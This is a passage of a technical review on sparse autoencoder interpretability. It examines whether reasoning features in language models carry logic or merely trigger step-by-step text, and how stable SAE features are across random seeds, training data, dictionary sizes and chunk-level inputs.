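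To test whether a feature affects the logic or only the amount of text, researchers can remove it while the length stays the same. In Qwen3-4B, He and colleagues removed 25 features at once. With the step-by-step instruction, accuracy on GSM8K fell from 61.1 to 12.1 per cent, while the average length rose from 421 to 479 tokens. On a set of logic puzzles, accuracy fell from 98.8 to 62.8 per cent and the length changed little.

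This seems to show that the features carry something the reasoning needs, but the drop in accuracy is suspiciously large. The same model scores 34.5 per cent on GSM8K and 83.2 per cent on the puzzles when it answers directly. If the features only triggered written reasoning, suppressing them should return accuracy to about those levels, but it falls far below them. Either the features contribute to each step, or suppressing them damages the output more generally. Suppressing random features would help distinguish these explanations, but He and colleagues used random features only as a control for amplification.

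Some answers may also have been incomplete. On GPQA, the same model averaged 510 tokens with very little variation and scored 18.8 per cent, lower than guessing would score. This suggests that a limit of about 512 tokens cut many answers short. If the same limit applied to GSM8K, where the suppressed answers averaged 479 tokens, many of them would have ended before reaching a final number.

A task with a one-token answer avoids the problem of length. The models in Kean and Boix-Adsera's study answered with a single digit, so text length can't explain why accuracy fell to chance when the researchers removed the logic subspace. But that subspace was trained for the task and is not an SAE feature.

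To tell whether a feature carries the logic or only triggers reasoning, a researcher has to change which conclusion the model should reach, rather than whether it reasons at all. One way is to copy the feature's activation from a problem with a different correct conclusion. The model's conclusion should change to match if the feature carries the logic, but stay the same if the feature is a trigger, because a trigger does the same job in both problems. Lindsey and colleagues ran this kind of test on features for a concept when they replaced Texas with California. Neither He and colleagues nor the three other studies described here ran it on a feature for reasoning.

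The other evidence suggests that feature 8629 acts as a trigger. It is most active at the start of a reply and fades quickly, and amplifying it a few tokens later has almost no effect. Among step-by-step answers, its activation was essentially uncorrelated with correctness (a correlation of −0.02). He and colleagues describe it as a sign of a reasoning mode rather than of good reasoning.

The feature also seems to be only one of several triggers. In 200 problems, its average peak activation early in the reply was 0.10 with the step-by-step instruction and 0.01 without. The instruction accounts for only about 2 per cent of the variation in that activation (a correlation of 0.14). Amplifying the feature is enough to start written reasoning, but it probably isn't necessary, because the model must often reason step by step with the feature barely active.

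Amplifying the feature also changes the first word of the reply. In one example, the model's most likely first tokens were a dollar sign and numbers such as "16". With the feature amplified, the most likely first token was "Let", which often begins a worked solution. A simple test would be to start every reply with "Let" without changing the activations. If accuracy still rose to about 73 per cent, amplifying the feature might improve accuracy only by changing the first word.

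The conditional arguments from the subspace study would be a better test for a validity feature than school mathematics. A researcher could copy a candidate feature from a valid argument into an invalid one with the same rule while the model writes out its reasoning. If the feature represents validity, the model should accept the invalid inference and build on it in later steps. If the feature triggers checking instead, the model would check both arguments and still reject the invalid one.

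## Whether a single feature is a stable unit

If researchers find a feature for checking in one sparse autoencoder (SAE) dictionary but not in a second trained on the same activations, the feature may reflect the first dictionary rather than the model. This matters most for the view that single features track steps of reasoning, because a step that the model represents as one unit should appear in both dictionaries. It matters less for attention-head circuits, Kean and Boix-Adsera's logic subspace and individual neurons, which don't depend on an SAE.

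### Training the same dictionary twice

SAE training starts from random weights, which depend on a number called the seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on the same activations in the same order and changed only the seed.

The Hungarian algorithm matched the features of two dictionaries by pairing each feature with a different partner so that the average cosine similarity was as high as possible. It was run once on the encoder's vectors, which determine when a feature is active, and once on the decoder's directions. A feature counted as shared if both runs chose the same partner and both similarities were at least 0.7.

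Two SAEs with about 33,000 features each, trained on Pythia-160M with different random seeds, shared 42 per cent of their features. For SAEs with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30 per cent. Among nine SAEs trained on Pythia with different seeds, about 35 per cent of the features in one SAE had no match in any of the other eight. Some of the unmatched features were easy to interpret, such as one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, so interpretable features do not necessarily recur in another SAE.

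Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured recurrence for each feature separately. They trained 96 SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, took one as the reference, and computed the share of the other 95 that contained a similar direction:

$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{1}{95}\sum_{k=1}^{95} \mathbf{1}\left\{\max_j \cos\left(e_i^{(0)}, e_j^{(k)}\right) \ge 0.7\right\}$$

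Here $e_i^{(0)}$ is the direction of feature $i$ in the reference SAE, $e_j^{(k)}$ is that of feature $j$ in SAE $k$, and the expression in braces counts as 1 when it is true. The average was about 0.75. Roughly 52 per cent of features were stable (recurring in at least 95 per cent of runs), and about 10 per cent were unstable (recurring in at most 5 per cent). These results look better than Paulo and Belrose's, probably in part because the test ignores the encoder and the dictionary was half as large.

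Stability also depends on the type of SAE. With about the same number of active features, an SAE with an L1 penalty had only 0.3 per cent unstable features, but it explained 83 per cent of the variation in the activations, against 89 per cent for the top-k SAE. *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) argues that even top-k SAEs can be highly consistent, and reports a score of 0.80 on a measure of how closely two dictionaries correspond. This score is an average, so some individual features may still have no match.

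In GPT-2, the features that failed to recur were mostly for fragments of text. The word "substring" appeared in 39 per cent of the automatic descriptions of unstable features and 11 per cent of those of stable ones. Removing unstable features also did little harm to reconstruction or to the model's predictions. This is mildly encouraging for step features, since important features are more likely to be stable. But many stable features respond to a single word. A detector of "therefore" might recur in nearly every run, so recurrence can't distinguish a feature for a logical step from one for a logical word.

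These figures also provide a baseline for Galichin and colleagues' result. They continued training an existing SAE on the reasoning model and found matches for 60 per cent of their reasoning features. Starting from an existing SAE rather than new random weights should make matches more likely, so the result is weak evidence about whether an SAE trained from scratch would contain the same features.

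### More data and equal reconstruction

In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) tested whether the differences disappear with more training data. They trained SAEs on 5, 25 and 50 million activations and compared each with a reference SAE trained on 500 million, using the same strict definition of a shared feature as Paulo and Belrose. BatchTopK, in the table, is a version of top-k that sets the number of active features for a whole batch of tokens rather than for each token.

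| Model | SAE type | Shared at 5 million (%) | At 25 million (%) | At 50 million (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | ReLU | 28.4 | 41.1 | 47.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B | BatchTopK | 2.2 | 16.9 | 28.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | ReLU | 18.6 | 25.2 | 29.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | BatchTopK | 1.1 | 8.8 | 18.2 |
| Pythia-160M | ReLU | 23.5 | 29.1 | 32.2 |
| Pythia-160M | BatchTopK | 1.7 | 8.4 | 14.9 |

More data improved matching in every case, but even with 50 million activations most features had no close match. Reconstruction was already good with little data. Ghosh and colleagues measured how well a model predicts text when the SAE's reconstruction replaces its activations, on a scale where 1 is normal performance and 0 is performance with the activations set to zero. In Qwen3-8B, one BatchTopK SAE scored 0.984 with 5 million activations and 0.989 with 500 million, although hardly any features matched at 5 million.

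For example, suppose a group of activations is spread evenly around a circle. One dictionary has three features, at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and another has features at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. Either dictionary can reconstruct any point on the circle from at most two of its features, and the average sparsity penalty is the same because the second dictionary is a rotation of the first. But the two dictionaries share no features, since each feature is 60 degrees from its nearest match in the other dictionary (a cosine of 0.5). Both have the same training loss, so the random starting weights determine which one training finds.

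Ghosh and colleagues prove that, under several conditions, an SAE trained on part of the data and one trained on all of it will converge to the same features as the data grows. One condition is that the best solution is unique, apart from the order of the features. The circle does not meet this condition, however much data is used.

Weaker matches were much more common. For the Gemma BatchTopK SAE at 5 million, the encoder and decoder gave the same partner for 67 per cent of features, but paired features could respond to different things. In one moderately similar pair from a ReLU SAE, the feature from the small run responded to medical topics such as cancer, while its partner responded to mathematical expressions and code. In a closely aligned pair, both features responded to comparatives, such as those followed by "than".

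Two details of the set-up make the low figures harder to interpret. The paper describes the number of training steps as fixed, but also describes the SAE as using each selected activation once. If each activation is used once, then with batches of 2,048, training takes about 2,400 steps on 5 million activations and about 244,000 on 500 million, so the smallest runs may not have finished learning. The SAEs also seem to have started from the same weights, because in two of the paper's three example pairs, the matched features have the same number in both dictionaries. If so, the study isolates the effect of data, and SAEs with different seeds might share even fewer features. Comparing two full-sized runs with different seeds would show how high the share of matched features could go.

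### Unstable features in a reproducible subspace

In the circle example, both dictionaries cover the same plane even though they share no arrows. Gerasimov and colleagues tested this explanation on artificial data with 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty of the features had their own directions, and these recurred in almost every run. The other 20 lay in a single plane and recurred only about a quarter of the time.

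The pattern is similar in GPT-2. The unstable features from one run span a smaller part of the residual stream than the stable ones, and unstable features from other runs span much the same part. A classifier trained to recognise unstable directions in one dictionary worked almost as well on another. This is better evidence of a shared subspace than the overlap between runs, because the unstable features span the equivalent of roughly 450 to 500 of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, and any two subspaces of that size overlap a lot.

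A model may still represent checking even if the feature for it disappears when researchers retrain the dictionary. The new dictionary may cover the same region with different features, in which case the group of features is the better unit. Zhang and colleagues steered the model with an average of several reflection features, and that average could be more reproducible than any single feature in it.

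Longer training doesn't eliminate unstable features in GPT-2, where their share levelled off at about 8 per cent after 10 billion tokens. Gerasimov and colleagues also trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, which has learned nothing. Few of the resulting features were stable, yet automatic descriptions of them could still score well. Features that a test of recurrence would reject might therefore pass a test based on their descriptions.

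### A negation feature that stays silent on "never"

Changing the size of the dictionary can change the features. A small dictionary might have one feature for negation that activates on "not", "no" and "never", while a larger one might have a separate feature for each word. This is called feature splitting. It does little harm if researchers notice it, because the three features together still cover negation.

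Feature absorption is harder to notice. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a feature that seems to represent a general concept but doesn't activate in some cases of it, because a more specific feature activates instead. In the negation example, the larger dictionary would keep a general feature that is active at "not" and "no", but a feature for "never" would replace it at that word.

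The sparsity penalty can cause a general feature to be inactive on a token that expresses its concept. Suppose the model represents "not" with a direction $n$ for negation, and "never" with $n + t$, where $t$ means "at any time" and $n$ and $t$ are orthogonal unit vectors. A dictionary with separate features for $n$ and $t$ needs two activations of 1 at "never", so the L1 penalty is proportional to 2. If the dictionary has a "never" feature with the combined direction $(n+t)/\sqrt{2}$, a single activation of $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$ gives the same reconstruction with a smaller penalty, and the general negation feature is inactive.

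Chanin and colleagues found absorption in features for spelling. One feature in a Gemma-2-2B SAE was active at most words that begin with S, but not at "short", where a feature for that word was active instead. Removing the "short" feature made the model much worse at naming the word's first letter, but removing only the part of the feature's direction that doesn't represent "starts with S" had no significant effect. They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and more of it in wider and sparser SAEs. They tested only first letters, so their results don't show how often absorption affects logical concepts.

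Absorption would distort the tests for logical features. If someone reworded "not" as "never", the negation feature would become inactive and look like a detector of the word "not". Ma and colleagues' search would count this as a miss, although the model represents both words with the same direction $n$. Ablation would also mislead, because removing the general feature would leave the model's representation of "never" intact. But absorption explains a failure only if another active feature supplies the missing direction, so anyone who uses it to defend a feature should identify that other feature.

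### No standard list of units

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) tests whether some dictionary size is the right one. A set of units is canonical, in the paper's sense, if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit divides into smaller ones).

To test completeness, they moved features from a larger SAE into a smaller one. Adding a feature improves the reconstruction if it captures something new, and worsens it if it only repeats what the smaller SAE already represents. In GPT-2, 657 of the features in an SAE with 1,536 had no close counterpart in an SAE with 768. One of these was for the phrase "make sure", so whether a researcher finds a feature for that phrase may depend on the size of the SAE. The phrase is also among the keywords that Zhang and colleagues compared with their labels for reasoning steps.

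Larger dictionaries are more complete, but their features are less atomic. To represent three colours and three shapes, a small dictionary can use six features, two of which activate for a blue square. A larger dictionary can use nine features, one for each combination of colour and shape, so that only one activates. The sparsity penalty favours the nine features, although they add no new concepts.

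Leask and colleagues looked for features that combine more basic ones by training a second SAE on the feature directions of the first. The second SAE approximated each of the 49,152 feature directions as a sum of about four directions from a set of 2,304. A feature for Albert Einstein, for example, broke down into directions for science, famous people, German, astronomy, electricity and words that start with a capital E. The second SAE explained only 55 per cent of the variation in the first SAE's directions.

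Studies of reasoning features are hard to compare because their dictionaries differ in size. Galichin and colleagues used 65,536 features, Zhang and colleagues used 2,048, and Venhoff and colleagues used 5 to 15. A feature for reflection in the smallest dictionary could correspond to dozens in the largest, each restricted to a topic or a phrase. Leask and colleagues recommend choosing a size to suit the task. That works for steering, but showing that the model itself has one feature for reflection requires evidence that doesn't depend on dictionary size.

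### Concepts that need more than one dimension

Some concepts may need more than one direction, whatever the dictionary size. Engels, Michaud and colleagues found in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in a circle. If the days are evenly spaced, adding two days is a rotation of two sevenths of a turn. Monday also comes right after Sunday on the circle, while on a line they would be at opposite ends. Experiments that changed such circles in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B gave evidence that the models use them to calculate with days and months.

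A plane can contain more than one concept. Engels and colleagues call a feature reducible if some rotation splits it into parts that vary independently, such as latitude and longitude, or into parts that never occur together. A circle representing the days of the week is irreducible, because knowing the position along one axis restricts the position along the other. An SAE can cover such a circle with many overlapping features, and different runs may place them differently. Engels and colleagues therefore grouped SAE features with similar directions and examined what each group reconstructed together.

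It is an open question whether any logical concept is irreducible in this sense. Kean and Boix-Adsera's rank-2 subspace in Qwen3-8B is not enough to show that one is. Their arguments differ in which half of the rule the fact concerns and in whether the fact affirms or denies that half, and all four combinations are equally common. If each axis of the subspace represented one of these properties, the subspace would reduce to two ordinary features. Showing that it is irreducible would require applying the reducibility test to the points in it.

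### A passage as the unit

Seeds, sizes and dimensions all concern the dictionary, but the choice of input matters as well. In *Beyond Token Scale*, Wang and colleagues give an SAE the average activation of a whole passage, or chunk, instead of one token at a time. For a chunk $A$ with $L$ tokens and activations $h_t$, the input is

$$\mu_A = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{t=1}^{L} h_t$$

Averaging weakens anything present at only one token. If "wait" adds 10 along some direction at one token out of 64, it adds only 0.16 to the average, while a direction with a value of 1 at every token still adds 1. The theorem on sparse coding assumes a strong cue and weak, varied content, and averaging shifts that balance towards whatever persists across tokens.

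Wang and colleagues trained three versions on layer 21 of Qwen3.5-9B-Base, each with 65,536 features and chunks of 32 to 512 tokens. Mean-Chunk reconstructs its input, the average $\mu_A$. Cross-Chunk predicts $\mu_B$, the average of the neighbouring chunk in the same document, which the model processes separately. This rewards information that the two chunks share, such as their topic. Joint-Chunk does both. They compared these with two SAEs that encode single tokens, an ordinary BatchTopK SAE and a Temporal SAE that also encourages neighbouring tokens to have similar features. They trained all five on the same billion tokens of text.

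For each reasoning relation, Wang and colleagues selected the feature that best separated it from the other relations and from ordinary text. They then tested each feature on their edited passages, which keep only the relation or only its cue words. Their summary score averages the percentage of relation-only passages where the feature is active and the percentage of cue-only passages where it is inactive, so a feature that is never active scores 50.

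The Temporal SAE detected the most passages when the cues were left in, but without them it detected under 5 per cent of the backtracking passages, against 66 per cent for Mean-Chunk. Encouraging neighbouring tokens to have similar features was evidently not enough to detect backtracking without the cues. Cross-Chunk did best at another task, matching neighbouring passages from the same document that had few words in common. It ranked the right passage in its top five 77.0 per cent of the time, against 64.1 per cent for the Temporal SAE.

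Some of the other results depend on a language model as judge. In one case, it judged whether the passages that activate a feature most strongly share a concept that no simple rule about wording explains. By this measure, 34.8 per cent of Mean-Chunk's features represent high-level concepts, compared with 17.2 per cent of BatchTopK's. The judge was not shown which SAE a feature came from, but naming a theme for a passage might still be easier than naming a role for a token. Venhoff and colleagues' results suggest caution, since a person fully agreed with a language model's names for only 8 of 15 categories.

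The detection scores come from activations and a fixed threshold, so they depend less on a judge's opinion, but they do depend on whether the edits removed the cues from the passages. The paper's example of backtracking without "wait" ends with "try another", and "another" is one of the ten words that Galichin and colleagues used to find reasoning features. A feature that detects only that phrase could therefore pass the test.

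Even so, this is probably the best evidence so far against the claim that SAE features follow single words, since it shows that one feature can detect most backtracking passages without the most obvious cues. The evidence covers one layer of one base model, and the SAEs were trained on general text rather than reasoning traces. Averaging is also poorly suited to logical operators, because a single "not" can reverse the meaning of a passage while barely changing its average.

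### What a claim about a logical feature should report

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research for AI safety, recommends that researchers report how stable their features are across seeds and present an SAE's features as one valid decomposition among several. It also recommends interventions that test whether a feature is necessary, sufficient and specific to its concept.

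A report on a feature should state how often it recurs across seeds and how many runs were tested. Three recurrences out of three are weaker evidence than they sound, because a feature that recurs only 37 per cent of the time would achieve that in about one case in 20. By the same one-in-20 standard, fourteen out of fourteen would rule out rates below about 80 per cent. The report should also give the rate for all features in the dictionary, because recurrence doesn't set a feature apart if three quarters of them recur. Matching directions isn't enough, so the matched features should also pass the same tests with rewordings and cue words.

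Researchers should repeat the search for a feature with smaller and larger dictionaries, and report whether the feature remains, splits or loses some of its cases to another feature. If it splits, they can test whether the parts together do what the original did. If a "negation" feature splits into separate features for "not" and "never", the evidence supports a group of features for negation rather than a single one.

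A feature that appears at only one layer may still be real but needs a narrower description. Comparisons across layers should use SAEs trained from different seeds. Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in its public Gemma Scope collection started from the same seed, so features from different layers of that collection may match partly because of the shared seed.
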